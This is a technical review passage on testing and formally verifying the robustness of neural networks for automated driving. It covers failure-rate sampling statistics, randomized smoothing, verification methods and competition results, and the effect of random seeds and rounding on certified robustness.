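A safety argument needs the probability of failure over the whole operating profile, which specifies how often each situation occurs in the ODD. Each sample is then an image drawn at random from the profile, with one random perturbation. The result is the average failure probability of all images, weighted by how often they occur. Zhao gives a formula for this average, but it compares the network's output on the perturbed image with its output on the original. A network that misses a pedestrian in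 both images would count as robust, so a safety argument should compare the output on the perturbed image with the true label instead.

Like the average perturbation loss, the average failure probability can hide images on which a network fails often. If network A fails on 0.1% of the noisy copies of every image, and network B fails on every copy of one image in a thousand and never on the others, both have an average failure probability of 0.1%. When the noise changes from frame to frame, network A will probably detect a pedestrian it missed in the next frame, but network B will keep missing a pedestrian in the situation where it fails. A report should therefore also state how many images have a failure probability above a chosen limit.

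### How many error-free samples a claim needs

If a network fails with probability p, the chance that it gets n independent samples right is (1 − p)^n. A team that wants to claim a rate below p has to make this chance small, because it is the chance that a network with exactly that rate passes the test by luck. Setting it equal to a, the accepted chance of error, and solving for n gives the zero-failure rule:

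n = ln(a) / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence, a is 0.05. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, the formula gives −2.9957 / −0.0010005 = 2,994.2, so the team needs 2,995 samples without an error. Other claims need the following numbers:

| Claimed failure rate | Samples at 95% confidence | Samples at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
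| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

At 95% confidence, the number of samples n is close to 3/p, where p is the failure rate. Raising the confidence to 99% increases n by only about half, while lowering p by a factor of ten increases n tenfold.

A network passes the test reliably only if its true error rate is far below the claimed limit. If its rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 samples without an error. Even at a tenth of the limit, it fails the test about one time in four.

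If one of the 2,995 samples fails, the confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 drops from 95% to 80%. At 95% confidence, the result supports only a rate below about 1 in 630. A test that allows one failure needs 4,742 samples to support the original claim, and the team must choose this plan before testing. If it starts with 2,995 samples and extends the test to 4,742 only after seeing a failure, a network with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has two chances to pass, and the risk of accepting it rises from 5% to 7.6%. If the team retrains the network to remove the error, it must start the test again with new samples.

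### Why video frames count for less

At 30 frames per second, a camera records 2,995 frames in about 100 seconds. Even if all are error-free, these frames do not support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, because the rule assumes independent samples. Successive frames are nearly identical, so correct detections and misses come in runs. In the extreme case, the network gets every frame of an encounter right or every frame wrong. Then 3,000 error-free frames from 100 encounters count as only 100 independent samples, which support a failure rate below about 1 in 34.

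The team can pick one random frame from each encounter, or count whole encounters and report a failure rate per encounter. Encounters on the same street on the same rainy afternoon are also correlated, so the samples should come from many different drives.

Noisy copies of the same image raise a similar problem. Testing 100 noisy copies of each of 30 images takes 3,000 forward passes but covers only 30 situations. With the same computation, the team could test 3,000 different images with one random perturbation each, which would give far better evidence about the operating profile.

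### Multilevel splitting for rare failures

Random sampling becomes expensive when failures are rare, because most samples only confirm that the network usually works. Webb and colleagues use adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of common ones. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) gives its other name, subset simulation. For one image, the method works as follows:

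1. Draw 10,000 random perturbations of the image and compute s for each.
2. Find the level that the highest tenth of the values reach, and keep only those 1,000 copies.
3. Duplicate the kept copies at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Change each copy slightly many times, rejecting every change that takes s back below the level. The accepted changes must also follow the chosen perturbation distribution.
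5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the new copies. Once at least a tenth of them make the network fail, set the level to zero and record the share that fail.
6. Multiply the shares from all rounds.

If five rounds each keep a tenth of the copies and 30% fail in the sixth, the failure probability is 0.1^5 × 0.3, or 3 in a million. The program would run forever on a network that never fails, so Webb and colleagues stop it when the product falls below a chosen threshold and report a probability of zero. Failure may still be possible in that case, with a probability below the threshold.

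Multilevel splitting was tested on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already settled 500 properties of this network, 172 of which had counterexamples. Multilevel splitting found a counterexample for all 172. Plain random sampling missed eight of them, even with ten billion samples per property. A typical run of multilevel splitting took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. On an image classifier with about two million weights, an estimate took 5 to 15 minutes.

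The advantage of splitting depends on how rare failures are. Webb and colleagues changed each of the 10,000 copies 1,000 times per round, so each round takes up to 10 million forward passes. Estimating a failure probability of one in a million takes six rounds, or up to 60 million passes, whereas the zero-failure rule can support a rate below one in a million with 3 million. For one in a billion, splitting needs up to 90 million passes and the zero-failure rule needs 3 billion. Splitting also requires inputs that the program can change gradually, such as noise or simulator settings, so it doesn't work with a fixed set of recorded drives.

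The estimate can be wrong if the copies change too little between rounds, because they remain near-duplicates and may gather around one cause of failure and miss another. In the experiments, making more changes to each copy improved the estimates, and keeping half the copies instead of a tenth introduced bias. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, decided against using the technique because it appeared to lack formal guarantees of high confidence. The technique is therefore most useful for finding rare failures and for ranking images by how close they are to one. The zero-failure rule is easier to defend as an acceptance criterion.

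### Importance sampling and when it misleads

Importance sampling concentrates the tests where engineers expect failures and corrects for this afterwards. If p(x) is the probability of a sample in operation and q(x) its probability in the test, the estimate is:

failure probability ≈ (1/n) × Σ p(x)/q(x)

The sum runs over the samples on which the network fails. Suppose heavy rain makes up 1% of driving but half of 2,000 tests. Each failure in heavy rain counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 failures, and each failure in other conditions as 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. With 40 failures in heavy rain and one in other conditions, the estimate is (0.8 + 1.98)/2,000, or 0.14%. This estimate is very uncertain because the single failure in other conditions contributes more than the 40 in heavy rain together.

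The method gives misleading estimates when the tests almost never include a condition in which the network often fails. Suppose a team expects failures in rain, but the network's weakness is low sun, which makes up 2% of driving and causes a failure in a tenth of cases. Low sun then contributes 0.2% to the failure probability. If only one test in 10,000 has low sun, a series of 5,000 tests has a 95% chance of containing no such failure, and the estimate then omits this contribution. In the other 5% of cases, a single failure is weighted by 0.02/0.0001 = 200 and puts the contribution at 4%, twenty times the true value. The estimate is correct on average, but it is usually much too low and still looks precise.

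Images make this worse because the weight p(x)/q(x) is the product of the ratios for all pixels. For a colour image of only 32 × 32 pixels, testing with Gaussian noise that is 5% stronger than in operation reduces the effective number of samples by a factor of about 600,000. Webb and colleagues rejected importance sampling methods for this reason. Importance sampling works better with a few parameters, such as rain, time of day and distance, if every condition in the ODD gets a reasonable share of the tests.

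### Predicting success under other conditions

The same kind of correction can predict how a network will perform in a new place. O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019), in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, consider a perception network tested in Palo Alto and intended for use in Seattle. They divide the conditions into regions, measure the success rate in each, and weight these rates by how common each region will be in operation.

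Suppose the network fails in 0.1% of dry situations and 1% of rainy ones. If it rains 5% of the time in the first city, the overall failure rate there is 0.145%. In a second city where it rains 40% of the time, the predicted rate is 0.46%. Weather records show how often it rains in the second city, so the prediction needs no labelled images from there.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without hitting a moving obstacle. They ran 100,000 tests and divided the conditions into 1,000 regions by obstacle speed, starting time and distance to the goal. They then predicted the shares of successes, harmless failures and collisions for four other mixtures of conditions, and compared the predictions with 100,000 new simulations of each. All the predictions were within 2% of the observed results. In the tests, collisions happened only with distant goals.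 Limiting the goal distance given to the network cut the collision rate from 5.47% to 0.007%.

An error of up to 2% is too large for a claim about a rate of 1 in 1,000. The regions held about 100 tests on average, and 100 tests without a collision support only the claim that the region's collision rate is below 3%. The method also requires at least one test in every region, so it can predict the effect of more rain but not the effect of snow if no test included snow. O'Brien and colleagues assume that the listed parameters fully determine the outcome. They acknowledge that this doesn't hold for camera images, since two rainy scenes can differ in thousands of ways, and leave perception to future work.

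### Randomized smoothing

Random noise can also be used to make a classifier more robust. Cohen and colleagues add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, run an ordinary classifier on each copy and take the majority vote. They call this procedure the smoothed classifier. If the vote is clear enough, they can prove that no small change to the original image would alter it. The certified radius, which is the size of the changes that the proof covers, is:

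R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here, p_A is a lower bound on the winning class's probability under noise, p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values.

The case of two classes shows where the formula comes from. Changing the image by an amount d shifts all its noisy copies by d. In the worst case, the boundary between the classes is flat and at right angles to the shift, and the winning class's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). The class keeps its majority as long as this value is above one half, so d must be smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). With p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

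Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates a lower limit from the votes. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to select the class and another 100,000 to estimate its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance that a certified radius was too large. If all 100,000 votes agree, the zero-failure rule with a = 0.001 gives p_A ≥ 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. More noise raises this maximum but makes the images harder to classify, as their results on the ImageNet photographs show:

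| Radius | Images classified correctly with at least this radius | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small. A change of size 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, alters each value by a third of a brightness level. A gradient attack that alters every value by 8 levels makes a change about 24 times as large, and a sticker on a vehicle may make a larger one still.

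*Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness and security, explains that the guarantee covers the smoothed classifier. It does not apply if the car runs the original network once per image. Running the smoothed classifier on 30 images per second, with even 1,000 votes per image, would require 30,000 forward passes per second. Each certificate also holds only for the image tested, so a new image on the road needs its own. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) notes that smoothing also shrinks decision boundaries, a problem that remains unsolved. A class that occupies a small region among the possible images can lose the vote to its neighbours.

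*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that randomized smoothing was designed for classification. A detector outputs a varying number of boxes, so there is no single answer to vote on. Segmentation is closer to classification because the network assigns a class to every pixel. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a method by Fischer and colleagues that certifies each pixel whose winning class has a probability above a threshold and gives no answer for the rest. An image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels needs about a million votes, one per pixel, so a 0.1% chance of error per pixel could mean a thousand wrong certificates. The method therefore limits the chance of even one wrong certificate in the image.

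A later method gives stronger certificates but needs about 15 times as many samples. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) cites a run on street scenes that took 153,600 samples and 1,204 seconds per image. The paper proposes a network with a built-in limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes, and reports that it provides comparable certificates about 600 times faster than smoothing. That makes certification during driving conceivable, but developers have to train a special network instead of certifying the one they have.

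### Worst-case or probabilistic robustness

Researchers disagree about which kind of robustness to measure. A network has worst-case robustness if no perturbation within a stated range makes it fail. Its probabilistic robustness is the probability that it withstands a random perturbation, which is one minus the failure probability.

The best argument for worst-case analysis is that attackers do not choose perturbations at random. A set of harmful perturbations can be so small that sampling never finds it, while an attacker with access to the gradient finds it at once. Webb and colleagues concede that their measure may be unsuitable against an effective adversary. Unlike a worst-case result, a failure probability also depends on the assumed distribution.

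Supporters of the probabilistic view reply that most disturbances on the road are not caused by an attacker, and that a worst-case test does not distinguish a network with one harmful perturbation from one with billions. Zhao links worst-case robustness to security and failure probabilities to safety, where it is enough to keep the risk below an acceptable level. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) adds that requiring robustness to most perturbations reduces accuracy less than requiring robustness to all of them.

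For weather, dirt and sensor noise, the probabilistic argument is stronger, but only if the team has measured how often these occur and how severe they are. Most research instead uses random pixel noise, which is easy to generate but provides little information about how a network performs in rain.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 13 training methods on 229 networks. They conclude that adversarial training, which trains the network on worst-case perturbations, usually improves both kinds of robustness more than methods designed for probabilistic robustness. The table shows four methods on small colour photographs, in percent. Noise of 0.03 changes each value by up to about 8 brightness levels, and noise of 0.1 by up to about 25. The last two columns are the products of clean accuracy and probabilistic robustness:

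| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Robust to noise of 0.03 | Robust to noise of 0.1 | Right before and after noise of 0.03 | Right before and after noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 0.0 | 97.6 | 61.7 | 92.6 | 58.5 |
| With random noise | 94.2 | 0.0 | 99.1 | 82.3 | 93.3 | 77.5 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8 | 46.3 | 99.6 | 96.6 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| Hybrid (AT-PR) | 86.4 | 44.0 | 99.7 | 97.0 | 86.1 | 83.8 |

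The ordinary network withstands 97.6% of the weaker random noise but fails on every attacked image, which confirms that random tests cannot replace attacks. The last two columns weaken the case for adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues measure probabilistic robustness only on images that the network classifies correctly without noise, so errors on clean images do not count. They report the loss of clean accuracy separately, yet write that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free". When clean errors also count, the adversarially trained network is the worst of the four under weak noise, but it beats the two networks trained without attacks under strong noise.

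Training a network to lower its failure probability can make it less resistant to attacks. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, give less weight to extreme perturbations during training. Compared with standard adversarial training, this raised one network's probabilistic robustness from 95.3% to 95.5% under moderate noise and from 77.0% to 80.6% under strong noise. But it lowered the network's accuracy under a gradient attack from 45.8% to 32.5%, which is a poor tradeoff for a camera that attackers can target.

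Zhao co-wrote both comparisons and the 2025 guide, so a replication by another group would be valuable. Neither comparison includes a driving task or natural disturbances such as rain.

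## Proving robustness for a whole set of inputs

Formal verification can rule out harmful perturbations that nobody has tried, which attacks and random samples cannot do because they test one input at a time. A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a limit on the output, and tries to prove that the output stays within the limit for every input in the set. The proof applies to the network itself, unlike the certificates from randomized smoothing.

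The usual set is a pixel ball, which contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε. For a classifier, the verifier must prove that the right class scores higher than every other class throughout the ball. For a network that outputs a steering angle or an acceleration, it can prove that this value stays within a set limit. A pixel ball contains an enormous number of images, but they are all near-copies of one original, and the next camera image needs a new proof.

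### Interval bounds on a small network

The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take, one layer after another. Suppose an invented cruise control network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both scaled sensor readings between −1 and 1. Its two ReLU neurons receive the sums a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂. The output is an acceleration in metres per second squared:

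y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b)

An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 2.5. The calculation has three steps:

1. The sums a and b both lie between −2 and 2.
2. After ReLU, each neuron outputs a value between 0 and 2.
3. The output y therefore lies between 0 and 4.

The upper bound of 4 is valid but too high to prove the claim. The true maximum is 2. The method gives 4 because it treats the two neurons as independent, although a can reach 2 only if x₂ is 1, and b only if x₂ is −1. In a deep network, this kind of error builds up from layer to layer.

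Dividing the input set into parts gives tighter bounds. If the engineer halves the range of x₂ and bounds each half separately, the overall bound falls to 3. Using four equal parts lowers it to 2.5, which proves the claim. This method works well for networks with a few inputs but is infeasible for images, since halving the range of only 1,000 pixels produces 2^1000 parts.

### Linear relaxation and branch and bound

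CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. If a neuron's sum z can range from a negative value l to a positive value u, its output never lies above the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU curve:

ReLU(z) ≤ u × (z − l) / (u − l)

In the example, l is −2 and u is 2, so the line is z/2 + 1. Using it for both neurons gives:

y ≤ (a/2 + 1) + (b/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

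The input x₂ cancels out, which removes part of the error in the interval bounds. A second line below the ReLU curve gives lower bounds in the same way. The new upper bound of 3 is still above 2.5 because the upper line runs above the curve between its ends.

Branch and bound removes the remaining error by treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. Where a neuron is on, its output equals its sum, and where it is off, its output is zero, so neither case needs the approximate line. The verifier splits only as far as necessary:

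| Case | Formula for the bound | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron off (a ≤ 0) | b/2 + 1 | 2 |
| First neuron on (a ≥ 0) | a + b/2 + 1 | 3 |
| First on, second off (b ≤ 0) | a | 2 |
| First on, second on (b ≥ 0) | a + b = 2x₁ | 2 |

The verifier settles the first case immediately. It cannot settle the second directly, so it splits it into the last two cases and settles both, which completes the proof. If the claim had been that y never exceeds 1.5, the search would have found a real counterexample, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Branch and bound is therefore exact if it has enough time.

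Neurons that stay on or stay off for the entire input set need no case split, but each of the others can double the number of cases. A larger perturbation size ε leaves more neurons to split, so the same network becomes harder to verify.

### Why exact verification is hard

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017, in the paper that introduced Reluplex, that deciding whether a set contains a counterexample is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Checking a proposed counterexample takes only one forward pass, but finding one is at least as hard as solving 3-SAT, the logic problem that also makes it hard to choose the best next image for triple coverage.

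*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark that turns 3-SAT problems into networks. In one possible translation, each logical variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and each clause becomes a neuron. For the clause "A or B or not C", the neuron computes ReLU(C − A − B), which is 1 if A and B are false and C is true, and 0 for every other combination of true and false. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if the inputs satisfy every clause.

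An input such as 0.5 is neither true nor false, but it could still help bring the first output to 1. To detect such inputs, two more neurons per variable compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, and the second output adds up these values. An input that brings the first output to 1 while keeping the second at 0 solves the logic problem. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore also solve 3-SAT fast, which no known method can do.

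NP-completeness concerns the worst case. The benchmark contains 100 such networks with up to 100 variables, and four of the thirteen tools in the competition solved them all. Networks used in practice can be easier or harder than these, so an engineer has to run a verifier to find out whether it will finish.

### Lipschitz bounds and the CLEVER score

If a network has Lipschitz constant L, changing each input by at most d changes the output by at most L × d. In the example, each of the two layers can at most double the largest change, which gives L = 4. The output is 0 at the centre, where both inputs are 0, so it stays below 2.5 as long as each input changes by less than 0.625.

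This takes very little computation, and the same constant applies to every image. But the true constant of the example network is 2, and the output stays below 2.5 until an input moves by 1.25, twice the proved distance. Overestimates multiply when the layers' constants are multiplied. If the factor for each of ten layers is twice as high as it needs to be, the result is 1,024 times too high and the proved distance is too small to be useful. Lipschitz bounds therefore work best for networks designed around them, like the segmentation network by Massena and colleagues.

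The CLEVER score avoids this pessimism by sampling. A program measures the slope of the output at many random points around an image, uses extreme value statistics to estimate the steepest slope in the region, and divides the network's margin by that estimate. On the example network, it would find the slope of 2 and return the correct distance of 1.25.

CLEVER estimates robustness but does not prove it. If the network's output changes steeply in only a millionth of the region, 10,000 random points have a 1% chance of hitting that part, so the score will usually be too high. If a preprocessing step rounds the pixel values, the measured slope is zero almost everywhere and the score is infinite. The study by Dong and colleagues used CLEVER as one of its two robustness measures, so part of the evidence against neuron coverage depends on this estimate.

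### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no perturbation in the set changes the answer. The network's true worst-case accuracy may be higher, because a verifier may fail to prove a property that holds, but it cannot exceed the accuracy measured under attacks that use the same set of perturbations.

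*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with images of handwritten digits, where one verifier certified 22% of the images and the upper limit on the robust share was 48%. Reporting only the 22% may understate the network's robustness, while the 48% includes images that nobody has proved robust.

The width of the interval matters when a team compares networks. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers whose developers trained them to be easy to certify. A verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified share, assuming that the verifier settled all other images. All values are in percent, and the images are small colour photographs:

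| Largest change per pixel | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified | Timeouts | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels of 255 | standard | 83.5 | 66.0 | 6.6 | 66.0–72.6 |
| 2 levels of 255 | wide | 85.4 | 60.3 | 14.3 | 60.3–74.6 |
| 8 levels of 255 | standard | 57.2 | 35.5 | 1.3 | 35.5–36.8 |
| 8 levels of 255 | wide | 57.7 | 34.6 | 1.3 | 34.6–35.9 |

At two levels, the standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide network's. The wide network may still be more robust, because the verifier ran out of time on one image in seven. An acceptance criterion based on certified accuracy should therefore name the verifier and the time limit, and a report should include the share of undecided images.

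The table also shows that making networks certifiable lowers their accuracy. Ordinary networks get about 95% of such photographs right. The networks in the last two rows get fewer than 60% right even without a perturbation, which would be unacceptable in a car.

### Saving time with cascades and batches

Maleki and colleagues run several verifiers from fastest to slowest and stop at the first proof. In their example, a method based on linear programming runs first, and a slower one based on semidefinite programming handles the remaining images. Together they certified 36% of the images in 72 minutes, compared with 22% in 156 minutes for the slower method alone.

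In theory, the slow method gives tighter bounds and should certify every image that the fast one does, but according to Maleki and colleagues, it often fails to converge in practice. The fast method certified 14% of the images, the slow one 22%, and the two together 36%, so apparently no image was certified by both. This is a good reason to try a second verifier before concluding that an image is not certifiable. However, a single faulty verifier is enough to make a cascade certify an image wrongly.

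*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) saves time by verifying several images together. Its exact verifier, BaVerLy, groups images of the same class that produce similar activation patterns. It bounds each image's ball separately up to a middle layer, merges the results into one larger set, and continues with that set. A successful proof covers all the images in the group. If the proof fails, BaVerLy separately analyses the image most likely to be responsible and continues with the rest.

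Merging in a middle layer works because a network's internal values for photographs of two cars are more alike than the photographs themselves. On small networks for digits and small photographs, the method was 2.3 times as fast as verifying images one by one, and at best it cut the time from 24 hours to 6. This helps a team with a large test set, but verification time still grows exponentially in the worst case.

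### Rules of the 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020, and its organisers run all the tools themselves. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The time limits in a benchmark may total at most six hours, so one with 72 instances can allow five minutes for each. The teams chose among three rented computers of equal cost, and most took one with 32 processor cores and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

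A correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, earned 10 points. A wrong answer lost 150, and "unknown" earned nothing. The organisers checked counterexamples by running the network on them, but had no such check for proofs. If a tool reported that a property held, they counted the answer as correct unless another tool produced a valid counterexample.

This rule matters to anyone who relies on a verifier. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the main ranking, had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner, α,β-CROWN, had one. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second and had no wrong answers in the main ranking, but that record is weaker evidence than a checked proof. Ladner and colleagues name a long-term goal of having verifiers produce proofs that a separate program can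 check. Until then, an assessor can ask for the same result from two verifiers that share no code.

### Results on driving-related networks

The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on four driving-related benchmarks and on vision transformers, a type of network that many recent perception systems use:

| Benchmark | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
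| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 | 480 s |
| YOLO | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 | 300 s |
| CCTSDB-YOLO | 39 | 11 | 28 | 0 | 350 s |
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 34 | 16 | 0 | 100 s |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 | 100 s |

Nearly all the weights in the three traffic-sign networks are either +1 or −1, which saves memory and energy. The networks have 0.9 to 1.8 million weights and take images of 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 pixels. The best of them recognises 96% of German signs. No tool proved any of the 45 properties, even those that allow a change of only one brightness level. The properties come from nine images, each tested at five strengths. The 36 counterexamples are not independent findings, because a counterexample at one strength is also valid at every greater strength.

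The YOLO benchmark uses a simplified version of the object detector YOLOv2 with a much smaller core. Its input is 52 × 52 pixels, or 8,112 values, compared with 6.2 million for a full-HD colour image. The verifier has to prove that at least one box still reports the right object with enough confidence. This rules out a complete miss of the object but not a false alarm. The benchmark's description also mentions no limit on where the box may lie, so a proof would not rule out a box in the wrong lane.

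Branch and bound also made a large difference in the YOLO results. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that combines a gradient attack with CROWN but never splits a neuron, proved 8 of the 72 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 66.

Four tools solved every instance of CCTSDB-YOLO. This is apparently the greatest success, but the network has only about 100,000 weights, and only two of its inputs vary within each set. Ladner and colleagues had not yet obtained descriptions of this benchmark or the one for cruise control, so it is unclear what a proof would imply for real driving.

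For cruise control, the tools' results contradict each other. α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 properties, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported counterexamples for 17. These add up to 51, so at least one property was both "proved" and "refuted", yet no tool received a penalty. The rules may explain this. When a counterexample violates the limit only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the result depends on how the computer rounds. Such a counterexample earns full points but does not count against a tool that reports a proof.

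The two vision transformers have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights. They classify 32 × 32 photographs with about 60% accuracy, and the properties to be proved allow a change of one brightness level. α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 properties undecided. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but this result needs confirmation. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and on a set of larger image classifiers it proved only 35 properties, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN. The organisers of the transformer benchmark had also removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "proved" would score as well as ACT.

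Whether a proof is possible depends on more than the number of weights. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, although some of these properties allow only a single pixel to change. Verifying ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons and five inputs each, once took days. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 of its instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Proof is therefore realistic today for a planning or control network with a few inputs, but not for a full-size camera network.

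### Pixel balls and real disturbances

A pixel ball, which lets every pixel change independently by a small amount, is a poor model of fog, which changes many pixels together by a large amount. Suppose a dark car 20 metres away has a brightness of 50 and the fog has a brightness of 200. At a visibility of 150 metres, the car keeps about 67% of its contrast, so its brightness rises to 0.67 × 50 + 0.33 × 200, or about 100. A ball with a radius of one or two brightness levels is therefore too small to contain the foggy image. Increasing the radius to 50 would include it, but would also include images in which any contrast of up to 100 levels has vanished, so no network could pass.

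Proofs for small balls around an input are relevant to slight sensor noise and to attackers who can alter the camera's data, but they cannot support a claim about robustness to weather.

A better approach is to describe the disturbance by a few parameters and prove the property for every value of them. For fog, an engineer can put an extra layer in front of the network:

image = (1 − t) × clear image + t × foggy image

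The verifier now varies a single input, t, between 0 and 1 instead of thousands of pixels, which usually makes the proof easier. The set contains every density between those of the two images and no unrelated noise.

Several VNN-COMP benchmarks work this way. In one, a generator network draws a road image with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates that distance. The verifier has to prove that the estimate stays close to the chosen value as the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings vary. The two best tools proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. In another benchmark, which applies a learned shear distortion to handwritten digits, six tools proved or disproved all 72 properties.

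A robustness proof for a whole set of inputs is only as realistic as the generator or formula that defines the set. If synthetic fog differs from real fog, a proof for all densities of synthetic fog may not hold for real fog, and a test with synthetic fog has the same weakness.

The verified sets can also be much smaller than their descriptions suggest. The MetaRoom benchmark on camera motion covers shifts of up to 0.01 millimetres in either direction and rotations of up to 0.00025 degrees. The best tools settled 99 of its 100 properties, but each proof about a shift covers a range of only 0.02 millimetres, so covering one centimetre would take 500 proofs per image. An assessor should convert the size of every verified set into physical units and compare it with the ODD.

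### Certified robustness and the random seed

Training starts from random weights and presents the data in random order, both of which depend on a number called the seed. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks that differed only in their seeds and verified each on the same 100 images, with a limit of five minutes per image. They repeated this for two tasks, recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) and detecting frost in pictures of Mars. The table shows the percentage of images certified:

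| Task | ε | Mean of ten networks | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 |

The accuracy of the digit networks varied by only 0.057 points, so they would look practically identical in an ordinary test, but their certified robustness differed by as much as 83 points. Even the average certified robustness of ten networks is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 75% at ε = 0.007.

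Le and Cao compare these deviations with the improvements of up to 9.85 points reported in 11 papers on certified robustness. None of the papers gives a confidence interval, and Le and Cao conclude that the claimed improvements are unconvincing. This conclusion is somewhat too strong, because they used ordinary training, whereas many methods in this field train networks specifically for certification, which may reduce the variation. The digit results also vary most where about half the images are certifiable, because a slight difference between networks then affects many images. Still, those who propose a new method should show that it improves results by more than a change of seed could.

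One possible reply is that a car runs one network, and a proof about that network holds regardless of what other seeds would have produced. Le and Cao object that choosing the best of ten seeds amounts to tuning on the test data, and that a lucky seed may do worse on new images. They split their 100 images into halves and checked whether the same networks did well on both. The correlation was above 0.96 for digits. For Mars frost, they give a minimum of 0.31 in one place and a value of 0.46 in another, and with ten networks neither is clearly different from zero.

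The reply is right about the individual proofs, but the objection is right about what they predict for other images. A team can address both points by choosing the network on one set of images and reporting its certified accuracy on another. It should also train the network several times and report the spread of results, because it will retrain the network for later software versions. If the current result depends on a lucky random seed, the next version's certified accuracy could fall by tens of percentage points without any change in ordinary accuracy.

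### Proofs and the computer in the car

Verifiers model a network as a formula over real numbers. Computers round after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. If a computer keeps three significant digits, evaluating 100 + 0.4 − 100 from left to right gives 0, because it rounds 100.4 to 100. Evaluating 100 − 100 + 0.4 gives 0.4. Graphics processors add numbers in an order that can change between devices, software versions and even runs.

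Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that a proof about a network's real-number formula need not hold for the program that runs in practice. They tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers, including versions of β-CROWN, on networks manipulated to behave differently under different arithmetic. Every configuration certified some networks that fail under another precision or order of operations. Many of the tools account for rounding, but only to obtain correct bounds for the real-number formula.

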